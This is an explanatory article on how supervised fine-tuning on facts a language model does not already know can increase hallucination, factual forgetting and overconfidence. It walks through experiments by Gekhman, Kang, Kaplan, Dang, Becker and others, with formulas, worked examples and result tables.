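# How more supervised fine-tuning data can make a language model hallucinate and forget

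## What does supervised fine-tuning do, and in what ways could more of it hurt?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model further on example answers. It follows pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Developers use SFT to make the pretrained model answer questions and carry out instructions. Modern pipelines use millions of examples, as Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues note in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026).

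Fine-tuning a language model on more examples can make it worse at answering factual questions, contrary to the common assumption in machine learning that more examples make a better model. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge from Token and Parameter Levels*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested closed-book question answering, where a model answers factual questions from its weights, with no documents supplied. Models fine-tuned on 1,920 questions and answers scored up to 14 percentage points (pp) lower than models fine-tuned on 240. Identifying possible causes requires knowing what fine-tuning does to the model and what exactly increased when the dataset grew.

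### How the training works

A language model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues text fluently but is poor at conversation. It may respond to a question with an answer, several more questions, or a remark that the question is important, because all of these follow questions in ordinary writing. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, explains that developers fine-tune the model because they want it to answer every time.

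Take the question "Where is Paris located?" with the answer "France", an example from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. SFT shows the model the question and adjusts its weights so that the answer becomes more probable. The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is

$$L(\theta) = -\big[\log p_\theta(a_1 \mid q) + \log p_\theta(a_2 \mid q, a_1) + \dots + \log p_\theta(a_n \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})\big]$$

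Here *q* is the question, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the tokens of the answer, θ denotes the model's weights, and *p*_θ is the probability the model assigns to each answer token given the question and the earlier answer tokens. The sum usually leaves out the question's tokens, so the model is trained to predict the answer but not the question.

If "France" is a single token and the base model gives it a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. At 0.9 the loss is 0.11, and it reaches zero only at a probability of 1. Now take another of Gekhman and colleagues' questions, "Where is Benedict located?", with the answer "Hubbard County". Their base model never produced that answer, however often they sampled it. The formula is the same for both questions. It has no term for whether the base model had the fact, and a low starting probability simply means a higher loss and a stronger correction. (To say that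 a model "knows" a fact is shorthand in this field for saying that it produces the right answer when prompted; Gekhman and colleagues' sampling test, SliCK, makes the shorthand exact.)

At each training step, the software takes a small group of examples, called a batch, and works out which direction to move the weights to lower the average loss on that batch. It then moves them a little in that direction, with the learning rate controlling how far. One pass through the whole training set is called an epoch.

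Full fine-tuning changes every weight. A popular alternative, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a square weight matrix with 4,096 rows, a LoRA addition of rank 64 has about 524,000 trainable numbers, roughly 3% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) found that, on the training task, LoRA recovered a median 98% of the improvement in loss that full fine-tuning achieved. It needed a learning rate about 33 times higher, so comparing the two methods at the same learning rate can be misleading.

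Researchers also want to know how far fine-tuning has moved a model, and for that they often use KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution over next tokens is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model's next token after the Paris question is "France" with probability 0.5, "Europe" with 0.3 and "Texas" with 0.2, and that fine-tuning changes these to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. With the fine-tuned model as *P* and the base model as *Q*, the KL divergence is 0.37. With the two swapped, it is 0.52, so the order matters. This shift is an improvement, even though the divergence only shows that the model's outputs have changed. A large KL divergence therefore doesn't show whether fine-tuning did damage.

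### Four things that "more data" can mean

Someone who reports that a model had more fine-tuning data may mean that it saw more distinct examples, that it made more passes through the same ones, that its weights went through more update steps, or that a larger share of its examples contained facts the base model did not know. In an ordinary training run several of these rise together. A single line of arithmetic ties the examples, passes and steps to each other:

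$$\text{steps} = \frac{\text{examples} \times \text{epochs}}{\text{batch size}}$$

Ye and colleagues trained for one epoch at batch size 8, so their 240 examples gave 240 / 8 = 30 steps (weight updates) and their 1,920 examples gave 1,920 / 8 = 240 steps. The larger run had eight times as many examples and steps, and either increase could explain the lower scores. The table compares their two runs with two hypothetical ones that would help distinguish these explanations.

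| Run | Examples | Epochs | Batch size | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, small | 240 | 1 | 8 | 30 |
| Ye and colleagues, large | 1,920 | 1 | 8 | 240 |
| Hypothetical: same examples, more steps | 240 | 8 | 8 | 240 |
| Hypothetical: more examples, same steps | 1,920 | 1 | 64 | 30 |

Neither hypothetical run is a perfect control. Eight passes over 240 examples add repetition as well as steps, and a batch of 64 averages over more examples before each update, so the steps themselves differ. Still, if accuracy fell in the run with eight passes and held in the run with the large batch, it would be hard to keep attributing lower accuracy to the number of examples.

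Other researchers have made similar comparisons on different tasks. Kopiczko and colleagues trained models on long worked solutions to problems, holding the number of updates at 51,200 with a batch size of one. Models trained for 32 passes over 1,600 examples averaged 39% accuracy on hard mathematics and science benchmarks, compared with 17% for models trained for one pass over 51,200 examples. Much of that gap arose because the single-pass models finished only 24% of their attempts, while the 32-pass models finished about 89%. O'Neill and colleagues seem to have found the reverse. Using data from three commercial tasks, they replaced repeated passes over 5,000 examples with fresh examples from a set of 10,000, keeping the total number of examples processed, including repeats, the same. Loss on unseen data fell in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average.

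The two results conflict less than they appear to. O'Neill and colleagues compared loss on unseen examples, and Kopiczko and colleagues also saw that loss rise with repetition while benchmark accuracy improved. In O'Neill and colleagues' runs, scores on the trained task held steady or rose through eight epochs even as the loss got worse. Whether fresh examples or more passes work better therefore depends heavily on what is measured, and neither team set out to measure recall of simple facts.

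Gekhman and colleagues varied the last factor, the share of unfamiliar facts, by keeping the dataset the same size and changing the percentage of examples whose answers the base model did not know. Outside such an experiment, the share of unfamiliar facts is easy to confuse with their number. If a third of the facts in a collection are unfamiliar, a sample of 240 contains 80 unfamiliar facts and a sample of 1,920 contains 640, so the model has eight times as many new facts to learn even though the share is the same. The number of passes through the data also matters, because a model may retain little of a fact after one pass but memorise it thoroughly after 50.

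### Three kinds of harm

People attribute three kinds of damage to fine-tuning: the model makes more false statements, it forgets things, or its confidence predicts less reliably whether it is right.

A hallucination is a false factual statement from a model. Many papers use the word for two situations that need separate treatment. If the base model answers "France" to the Paris question and the fine-tuned model answers "Texas", the model has lost an answer that it had. If the fine-tuned model answers "Louisiana" to the Benedict question, it is guessing, because it had no correct answer to lose. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reserves "hallucination" for an incorrect answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, and also calls this factual forgetting. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control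 How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) studies the guessing.

A plain accuracy score falls when a model forgets the answer about Paris, but it does not change when the model starts guessing about Benedict, because that question scored zero before and still does. The score would also stay the same if the model learned to reply "I don't know" about Benedict. To detect guessing, a researcher has to count how often the model gives an answer and how often it declines. Gekhman and colleagues' base model already produced "Louisiana" and "New Mexico" for Benedict when they prompted it with a few solved examples, so fine-tuning cannot be the only cause of the guessing. It might still make guessing more common or remove the signs of doubt.

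As well as facts, a model can lose skills that its training examples don't use. O'Neill and colleagues found that general instruction-following declined with additional epochs in about half of their runs. Models may lose skills and facts for different reasons, so evidence about one kind of forgetting is only weak evidence about the other.

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. About 80% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error, the usual summary figure, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Calibration can worsen even if the model forgets nothing. If a model gave its guess about Benedict a probability of 0.3 before fine-tuning and gives the same guess 0.95 afterwards, it is no less accurate, but anyone relying on its confidence is worse off. There is some reason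 to expect this, because the loss keeps falling as the probabilities of the training answers rise towards 1. Whether the excess confidence carries over to new questions has to be measured.

### Where the worry came from

The suspicion that imitation teaches a model to make things up is older than the experiments. Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, set it out as a general problem with training on human demonstrations, which researchers also call behaviour cloning. The person who writes the demonstration may have information that the model lacks. Call that hidden information *h* and the text *x*. A model that imitates the text as well as it can will reproduce the distribution

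$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

and sampling from this is equivalent to drawing a value of *h* at random from the model's prior beliefs and then writing as though that value were an established fact. Someone who knows where Benedict is writes "Hubbard County" without hedging. A model that has picked up the manner and lacks the fact will pick a plausible place and state it just as flatly. Gao's particular concern was that nothing signals the failure when it happens.

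The argument reached a much wider audience through *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a lecture that OpenAI co-founder John Schulman gave at Berkeley in April. According to The Decoder, Schulman described the base model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, and fine-tuning as teaching it a function that uses the graph to produce answers. If the graph already records that Star Wars is science fiction, an example about its genre teaches the model only to answer correctly. But if the graph has no entry for the spin-off film about Han Solo, training on the correct title, "Solo", teaches the model to answer even when it lacks the information. The people who write training examples can seldom tell which facts the model already has. Schulman expected the problem to be worse for small models trained on a larger model's output, because the larger model contains more facts.

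Goldberg wrote the argument up the same month, credited it to Schulman, and limited it to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge. This excludes tasks where the text is supplied or where the model is meant to invent. When the model lacks the answer, Goldberg wrote, training may lead it to memorise that one question-answer pair, which does no harm, or to generalise, which teaches it to make things up. He thought this argument for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and receives scores for them, "provably holds". That seems too strong, because the argument depends on how far models memorise and how far they generalise, which no proof settles.

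Readers objected in the comments. One cited OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in which the SFT models hallucinated less than the base model. That result is real, but it concerns tasks such as summarising, where the model is given the source text, and Goldberg had excluded those tasks. A more fundamental objection concerns Schulman's picture, in which fine-tuning changes only what sits on top of the graph and not the graph itself. If fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, it is unclear why it would not add "Solo" to the graph, as pretraining would have done.

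The conjecture relies on the view, which many researchers held anyway, that pretraining stores a model's knowledge and fine-tuning mostly exposes it. Zhou and colleagues named this view the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis in 2023 and supported it by fine-tuning a competitive assistant, LIMA, on only about 1,000 carefully chosen examples. The hypothesis implies that a great deal of SFT data is unnecessary, but not that the extra data is harmful. Gekhman and colleagues accept that most knowledge comes from pretraining but doubt that fine-tuning teaches only style, because the choice of facts in the training set changed how well their model used what it already knew. Models can also learn new facts if fine-tuning runs long enough. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, a small model eventually answered about 95% of the unfamiliar training questions correctly.

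## Does training on facts the model does not know make it hallucinate?

A model that learns new facts through fine-tuning starts to give wrong answers to some short factual questions it used to get right. In the best-known experiment, Gekhman and colleagues first identified which facts were new to PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model from 2023. They then fine-tuned it on equal-sized sets of questions with different shares of these new facts. The damage was absent when training stopped early and large when it continued.

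### How SliCK sorts facts

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a public dataset of questions built from entries in the database Wikidata. Each entry links a subject to an object through a relation, and each relation has one question wording, such as "Where is [E] located?" or "Who is [E] married to?". Gekhman and colleagues picked 12 relations at random for training and testing, and set aside seven others for a separate test. They discarded questions with several correct answers, and removed any training question that shared a subject or an answer with a test question, so that the model could not answer a test question with something it had just learned.

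They then ran each question through SliCK, short for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge:

1. Put four solved questions of the same relation in front of the question, which shows the base model that it should give a short answer.
2. Record the greedy answer, which is what the model writes if it always picks the most probable next token.
3. Record 16 more answers at a temperature of 0.5, a setting that lets less probable tokens through some of the time.
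4. Do the same with nine other random sets of four solved questions, for a total of 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers.
5. Count how many of these match the reference answer exactly.

| Category | Correct greedy answers | Correct sampled answers | Example (reference answer) | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All 10 | Any number | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
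| MaybeKnown | 1 to 9 | Any number | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None | At least 1 | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | None | None | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

For Toledo District, the greedy answer was sometimes Punta Gorda and sometimes Belmopan, depending on which solved questions came before it. For Scott McGrew, the greedy answers were wrong ("Film director", "Actor"), but "Journalist" appeared among the samples. HighlyKnown, MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown together count as Known. This definition is generous because one correct answer in 170 tries is enough, and a correct answer about someone's job could be luck.

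The opposite mistake, labelling a fact Unknown when the model does know it, would undermine the experiment more, but it seems to be rare. Gekhman and colleagues read 100 answers that had failed the exact match and judged 90 to be plainly wrong. The other 10 were paraphrases or were more or less specific than the reference answer. After fine-tuning, none of the models whose results they broke down by category answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

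The team decided against using invented facts as new knowledge, although they would have been easier to produce. Teaching the model that Barack Obama was born in London would contradict a fact it had already learned instead of adding a new one. Questions about invented people would leave out the more common case, in which the model has seen the person's name in training but has not learned the fact.

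### What happened as the Unknown share rose

Every training set had 6,142 questions and the same mix of relations. Training ran for 50 epochs of 48 steps each, about 2,400 steps in all, with a batch size of 128. By the end, the model answered every training question correctly. The team also recorded results at the early-stopping point, when accuracy on a separate development set peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs.

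At every training length, test accuracy was lower when more of the training facts were Unknown. The cost of training past the early-stopping point also grew with the Unknown share:

| Unknown share of the training set | Test accuracy at early stopping | Test accuracy after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| About a third (the dataset's natural mix) | 43.5% | 41.8% |
| Half | 43.0% | 38.8% |
| All | 37.5% | 25.8% |

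The accuracies look low partly because about a third of the 10,481 test questions are Unknown, and the model almost never gets those right. With the half-Unknown training set, accuracy falls by 4.2 percentage points, or about 440 questions.

The model learned the Known examples much faster than the Unknown ones. By the early-stopping point, it answered most of the Known training examples correctly, but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. It learned the rest over the later epochs, and accuracy on the development set fell as it did so.

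Because the total is fixed at 6,142 examples, every Unknown example replaces a Known one, so any drop in accuracy might come from having fewer Known examples rather than from the Unknown ones. To check, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the Unknown examples from each training set and trained on the rest, which for the half-Unknown set was 3,071 Known examples. At the early-stopping point, accuracy was almost identical with and without the Unknown examples. After 50 epochs, models trained on the full sets were clearly less accurate than those trained on only the Known examples, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples.

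This control also tests the effect of adding data. Adding 3,071 Unknown examples to 3,071 Known ones did not help when training stopped early, and it made the model worse when training ran for 50 epochs. The extra training steps probably don't explain the decline, although the larger set takes twice as many steps to complete 50 epochs. Models trained on Known examples alone lost very little accuracy between early stopping and epoch 50, even though their number of steps increased at least fivefold in that time.

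The results held up when the team raised the learning rate tenfold and when they lowered it tenfold.

### Putting a number on the damage

After each epoch of every run, the team recorded the test accuracy and how many Known and Unknown training examples the model had fitted so far. A linear regression on these figures gave

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{Known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{Unknown}}}{|D|}$$

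where accuracy is in percent, the two *N*s count fitted examples, and |*D*| is the size of the training set. The R² was 0.86, which means that the two fitted shares account for 86% of the variation in accuracy. The coefficients are of similar size and opposite sign, so fitting one more Unknown example roughly cancels the benefit of fitting one more Known example.

Suppose half the training examples are Unknown, and at the early-stopping point the model has fitted 90% of the Known examples and 10% of the Unknown ones. Those are 45% and 5% of the whole set, so the predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.45 − 8.3 × 0.05, or about 39.8%. Once the model has fitted every example, both shares are 50% and the predicted accuracy drops to 36.4%.

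The measured accuracies for the half-Unknown set were 43.0% and 38.8%. The formula's predictions are two or three points too low in both places, but the size of the fall is about right (3.4 points predicted, 4.2 measured). For a training set made up entirely of Unknown facts, the formula predicts 28.6% accuracy once the model has fitted them all, but the measured accuracy was 25.8%. The formula is therefore best treated as a rule of thumb.

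Two problems limit what the R² can show. Successive epochs of the same run resemble each other, so the data points are far from independent. Both fitted counts also rise during training, which makes it hard for a regression to separate the effect of learning the Unknown facts from the effect of training longer. The deletion control is better evidence for distinguishing these effects.

Gekhman and colleagues repeated the exercise with the seven relations they had kept out of training, which include "Who founded [E]?" and "Which company is [E] produced by?". The equation became

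$$\text{accuracy} = 36.2 + 3.2\,\frac{N_{\text{Known}}}{|D|} - 3.0\,\frac{N_{\text{Unknown}}}{|D|}$$

with an R² of 0.95. In the worked example, the predicted fall shrinks from 3.4 pp to 1.2 pp. The largest drops they measured were 14 pp on the trained relations and 6 pp on the others. So learning where obscure places are made the model somewhat worse at naming the founders of companies, which is a surprising amount of spread for such unrelated questions.

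### Is a lost answer a hallucination?

The experiment's conclusions about hallucination are inferred from accuracy. This inference is sound within limits, because the models answered every test question, so every miss was a false statement, apart from the few marked wrong only because of their wording. Models get Unknown questions wrong whatever the training set, so when one fine-tuned model scores lower than another, the difference must come from questions whose answers the base model could produce. The scores by category support this. After 50 epochs on Unknown facts alone, the model answered 55.8% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly, compared with 95.6% at early stopping.

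Accuracy can't show whether the lost facts are gone from the weights or are only harder to retrieve. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge this and count both as hallucination. The distinction makes little difference to someone using the model.

A bigger gap is that accuracy doesn't measure whether the model guesses more often, which is what Schulman's conjecture was about. Gekhman and colleagues took the spread to new relations as a sign that the model had learned to give answers with no basis in its knowledge. That may be right, but interference between new facts and old ones would also lower accuracy, and Kaplan and colleagues found evidence of such interference by training on made-up place names. The PaLM experiment establishes only that the model forgot facts.

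### The same test on other models

Gekhman and colleagues used a single model because SliCK alone required more than 15 million answers from it. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test on three smaller, openly available models: Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion and with 7 billion parameters (weights), and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. To sharpen the contrast, they trained only on HighlyKnown and Unknown questions, 8,000 of each, from four relations. They then measured accuracy on HighlyKnown facts kept out of training.

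In the smallest model, accuracy on these held-out known facts peaked at 93% within the first one or two epochs, while the model was learning the question-and-answer format. Accuracy then fell as the model learned the Unknown facts and levelled off once it had learned them, ending at 78.0%. When the team trained the model on the 8,000 known facts alone, accuracy stayed stable and ended at 95.8%. The two larger models lost less accuracy, ending at 85–86% with the Unknown facts and 95–97% without them.

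Both runs contain the same 8,000 Known examples, so a shortage of Known examples cannot explain the accuracy gap, as it could in the PaLM experiment. The mixed run took twice as many steps per epoch, but the extra steps are unlikely to account for a gap of almost 18 percentage points, because accuracy in the known-only run held steady throughout.

A few epochs are not always safe. The decline in Qwen began after one or two epochs, while PaLM 2-S peaked after 5 to 10. But epochs are a poor unit for this comparison because they differ in length. With 16,000 examples and a batch size of 16, one epoch of Kaplan and colleagues' Qwen training is 1,000 steps, about 20 times as many as in the PaLM runs. The Qwen runs also used a learning rate five times higher.

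Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less firmly. On held-out MaybeKnown facts, it fell from about 64% to 43% in the smallest model and by 18–19 pp in the larger ones. For WeaklyKnown facts, however, training on HighlyKnown facts alone did more damage. The smallest model's accuracy on them started at 15–17% and ended at about 14% after training on the mixed set, but at 4–5% after training on HighlyKnown facts alone. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training only on easy facts makes weakly known ones harder to recall, though they did not test this. Whatever the reason, a training set with no new facts can still lower accuracy on some of what the model knows. This fits with the PaLM study, in which training on MaybeKnown facts gave better overall accuracy than training on HighlyKnown ones.

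### When a whole type of fact is new

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, controlled which facts the model knew. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject. They gave Qwen 2.5-1.5B extra pretraining on short biographies of 2,000 of them and left the other 1,000 unknown. They used half of those 2,000 people for the training questions on known facts and the other half for the test questions.

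They trained a baseline model on known facts of all four types. They then replaced all the facts of one type, such as birth years, with facts about the unknown people. After three epochs, accuracy on test questions of that type fell from 54% to 25%, averaged over the four types. Accuracy on the other three types fell by only about 1.5 percentage points. On real questions from EntityQuestions, it fell by about 3.5 points from a baseline of 20%.

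A model may forget facts from brief extra pretraining more easily than facts from its original pretraining, and the baseline model got only 44–65% of the added facts right. But Dang and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with real facts from EntityQuestions. Accuracy fell by an average of 37% on the affected type, 3% on the other trained types and 7% on a broader mix of questions.

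This makes the early-stopping result somewhat less reassuring, because three epochs is an ordinary training length. The team trained other models for 20 epochs so that they would learn most of the unknown facts, which suggests that the harm had already appeared by three epochs, when learning was still far from complete.

The results probably differ because the two teams distributed the new facts differently. Gekhman and colleagues drew the same percentage of Unknown examples from every relation, so each relation kept some Known examples unless the entire set was Unknown. Dang and colleagues made every fact of one type unknown. To test whether this mattered, they then replaced between 5% and 100% of one type's facts with unknown ones. When they kept the remaining known facts of that type in the training set, accuracy declined slowly until the unknown facts dominated. When they removed those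 known facts, accuracy dropped sharply even with few unknown facts.

So the overall share of new facts poorly predicts how much harm they do. A few hundred unfamiliar facts could do a lot of harm if they are the only examples of their type, as when a company adds questions about its own product codes to a general training set. A thousand may do little in a short training run if they are scattered among familiar facts of the same type.

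### Longer answers

The findings so far are about answers of a word or two, each containing one fact. Most fine-tuning data isn't like this, and there is less evidence for longer answers.

Dang and colleagues also tested longer answers, using 12 reasoning tasks. For example, the model had to work out the year of the 10th anniversary of an invented person's death by writing down the year of death and then adding 10. When the team replaced the facts in one task with unknown ones, accuracy on that task fell in all 12 cases, by between 6.5 and 59 percentage points. It fell least when the model had to say which of two people died first, where a guess is right half the time. These longer answers still depend on just one or two recalled facts.

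To test more realistic data, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset in which facts appear only in passing. Accuracy on held-out factual questions ended at 79.5%, 7.4 percentage points below the highest point in any of their runs and 2.6 points below the base model. This loss was smaller than in the experiments built around facts. They did not run Alpaca without the unfamiliar facts, so it is only a reasonable guess that those facts caused the decline.

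There is one large comparison of released models, *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* by Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026). They built SciFactCheck, a benchmark of 2,500 prompts for 200-word paragraphs, each about a scientific concept. They tested 18 models, including seven pairs of a general-purpose model and a version of it trained further on scientific material. Software split every paragraph into separate claims and checked each one against the survey paper or encyclopedia article that the concept came from. The score is roughly the share of claims that the source supports, with a penalty for very short paragraphs.

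They conclude that scientific fine-tuning makes models less reliable. On average the scientific models did score lower, with a median of 0.632 against 0.667, though the difference is small compared with the spread between paragraphs (0.15 standard deviations). The individual pairs are more informative, especially alongside the training that each scientific model received:

| Scientific model | Extra training | General model's mean score | Scientific model's mean score |
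|---|---|---|---|
| SciTulu 7B | Fine-tuning | 0.627 | 0.632 |
| SciTulu 70B | Fine-tuning | 0.656 | 0.655 |
| OpenScholar 8B | Fine-tuning | 0.650 | 0.628 |
| SciLitLLM 7B | More pretraining, then fine-tuning | 0.652 | 0.598 |
| SciLitLLM 14B | More pretraining, then fine-tuning | 0.667 | 0.604 |
| S1-Base 8B | More pretraining, then fine-tuning | 0.671 | 0.605 |
| S1-Base 32B | More pretraining, then fine-tuning | 0.660 | 0.608 |

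All four models with large drops also had continued pretraining on scientific text. The three models with only fine-tuning changed little, and OpenScholar scored higher than its general counterpart when Abu Ahmad and colleagues checked claims against web search results instead. Seven pairs from four developers are too few to show that the extra pretraining caused the drops, and they are also weak evidence that SFT did.

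The scores are not very reliable. People with degrees in the relevant fields judged a sample of 958 claims, and the software's verdicts matched theirs barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.05, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The web-search version reached 0.27, and the human judges agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.30.

Invented references are easier to detect, and the results for them are more consistent. The team also prompted each model for references to support its paragraph and looked them up in CrossRef, a registry of scholarly publications. The scientific model scored worse in all seven pairs, partly because the score also penalises a model for giving few references, and some scientific models gave far fewer. SciTulu 70B averaged 2.1 per paragraph, compared with 5.1 for its general counterpart. Nobody ran SliCK or a similar method on the general models,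 so it is unknown how many of the facts in the scientific training data were new to them.

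## Why does a fine-tuned model guess at what it never knew?

Schulman's concern was that fine-tuning could make a model more likely to guess, which accuracy scores cannot show. Kang and colleagues proposed a testable version of his idea, in which a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions in the same way that its fine-tuning data answered them. If those answers were specific and confident, the model's answers would be too, even when it lacks the facts.

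### The blind guess

If the base model already links a question to its answer, SFT only has to strengthen that link. If there is no link, the model can still lower its loss by learning which answers are common. Suppose many of the unfamiliar "Where is...?" questions in a training set have answers that are American places. Making American places more probable lowers the average loss on these questions, even if the model cannot tell which place answers which question.

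Kang and colleagues call the best answer of this sort a "blind guess":

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{Q} \sum_{i \in U} \mathcal{L}(Q, s_i)$$

Here *U* is the set of unfamiliar training examples, *s*ᵢ is the training answer in example *i*, and 𝓛 is the loss. *Q* is the single distribution over answers with the lowest total loss across *U*. The questions do not appear in the formula, so the guess is the same for all of them.

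With the SFT loss, the blind guess matches how often each answer occurs among the unfamiliar examples. Suppose a multiple-choice exam has options A to D, and the training answers to its unfamiliar questions are half B and half C. A model that gives B and C a probability of 0.5 each has an average loss of 0.69 on these questions, compared with 1.39 if it spreads its probability evenly over all four options. If the training answer to every unfamiliar question is instead "I don't know", the model can bring the loss close to zero without learning any facts.

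In this calculation, the blind guess depends on the mix of answers, not the number of examples, so 640 unfamiliar examples give the same blind guess as 80 with the same mix. On this account, more data can increase guessing only by changing the mix or by training the habit more thoroughly.

The formula is idealised, because a real model uses the wording of the question, answering "where" with a place and "when" with a date, and often knows a little about the subject. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't cover such partly familiar questions. Their account also fits best early in training, when a model has memorised few of the unfamiliar answers. Once a model has memorised nearly all of them, as Kaplan and colleagues' small model did, a blind guess is no longer the best way to lower the loss. It is unclear whether a model still guesses on new questions by that point.

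### Changing the guess by changing the training answers

Kang and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 7B, Meta's 2023 model, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. They counted an MMLU question as unfamiliar if the base model, after seeing a few solved examples, gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%. A TriviaQA question was unfamiliar if more than six of 12 sampled answers were wrong. Both tests are much looser than SliCK's test for Unknown facts, which requires the model to answer wrong every time.

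The MMLU experiment compared two models. The first model's training answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The second model's were spread evenly for familiar questions, but were half B and half C for unfamiliar ones. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even split over the four letters, and the second model's approached half B and half C, as the formula predicts.

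The TriviaQA experiment had three versions of the training set. The first gave the correct answer to every question, and the model fine-tuned on it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". The model fine-tuned on that version still answered most familiar questions correctly, but said "I don't know" more often as the questions became less familiar. The third put the same number of "I don't know" answers on randomly chosen questions. That model also declined some questions, but no more often when they were unfamiliar.

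The random version is a control showing that training on "I don't know" isn't enough by itself to make a model appropriately cautious. It also implies that the base model has some internal signal of whether a question is familiar, since fine-tuning was able to attach a response to that signal. Kang and colleagues later reported further support from experiments with a second model, Mistral 7B.

This guessing also occurs in longer answers. The team trained Llama 2 to describe the premise of a film or book, using opening sentences from Wikipedia. For less familiar titles, its descriptions stayed about as detailed but became less accurate. It described *Sam and Friends*, a puppet show, as the story of a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy.

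These experiments varied only the training answers to unfamiliar questions, so they are strong evidence that unfamiliar examples shape a model's guesses. They are weaker evidence that adding such examples makes a model guess more often, because they didn't vary the number of unfamiliar examples or measure how often the base model guessed before fine-tuning.

### A test on ordinary instruction data

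*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of unfamiliar content directly. It took about 3,500 prompts and answers from OpenAssistant, a crowd-sourced collection of conversations, and used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to split each answer into separate claims. GPT-5-mini then wrote five questions about each factual claim, and the base model, Qwen 3 4B, answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got a matching answer and no more than two got a contradicting one.

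One training answer stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten times, the base model gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. The claim was true, but the model did not know it. Overall, the model knew roughly four-fifths of the factual claims.

The team then built three training sets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They kept only known factual claims in one set, equal numbers of known and unknown claims in another, and only unknown claims in the last. All three sets kept claims that need no factual knowledge. The training settings were also the same, so only the content of the answers differed.

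Each fine-tuned model wrote biographies of 500 people and descriptions of 500 subjects from WildHalu, a benchmark in which about half the subjects have no Wikipedia page. Software split the text into claims and checked them against Wikipedia or web search results. The percentages exclude refusals.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Claims per training answer | Biographies refused | Biography claims supported | WildHalu prompts refused | WildHalu claims supported |
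|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 51.8% | 97 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 39.5% | 45 | 78.7% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 39.1% | 22 | 79.0% |

The models differed most strikingly in their refusals. All three were trained on 302 refusals, yet one refused 214 biographies and another refused four. This resembles the TriviaQA result. The all-known set had refusals where the model lacked the facts and full answers where it had them. In the other two sets, the training answers also stated facts the model lacked, so unfamiliar facts were no longer reliably paired with refusals. Becker and colleagues found the same pattern on questions about invented concepts, where the models trained on unknown claims refused less reliably and less selectively.

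The refusals also make the accuracy gain harder to interpret. A model that declines to write about obscure people will have a higher share of supported claims, even if it is no more accurate about everyone else. Converting the shares into counts gives roughly 2,500 false claims for the all-known model and about 6,500 for the half-known model. But the all-known model also made about 1,600 fewer supported claims (2,679 against 4,268). Much of its advantage may come from declining to answer in some cases.

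The model fine-tuned on the half-known set did no better than the one fine-tuned on the all-unknown set. Going from all known to half known lowered the share of supported claims by 12.3 percentage points on biographies and 6.0 on WildHalu, while removing the remaining known claims changed it by less than half a point on either. If the effect were linear, as in Gekhman and colleagues' regression, the half-known model would have scored about 45% on biographies and 82% on WildHalu.

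The way the team mixed the claims may explain this. They balanced known and unknown claims within each answer, so hardly any factual answers in the half-known set stayed within the model's knowledge. In Gekhman and colleagues' half-Unknown set, by contrast, the model could answer half the questions. If the harm depends on whether the model sees examples of stopping where its knowledge stops, a few unknown claims in every answer could do nearly as much harm as answers consisting only of unknown claims.

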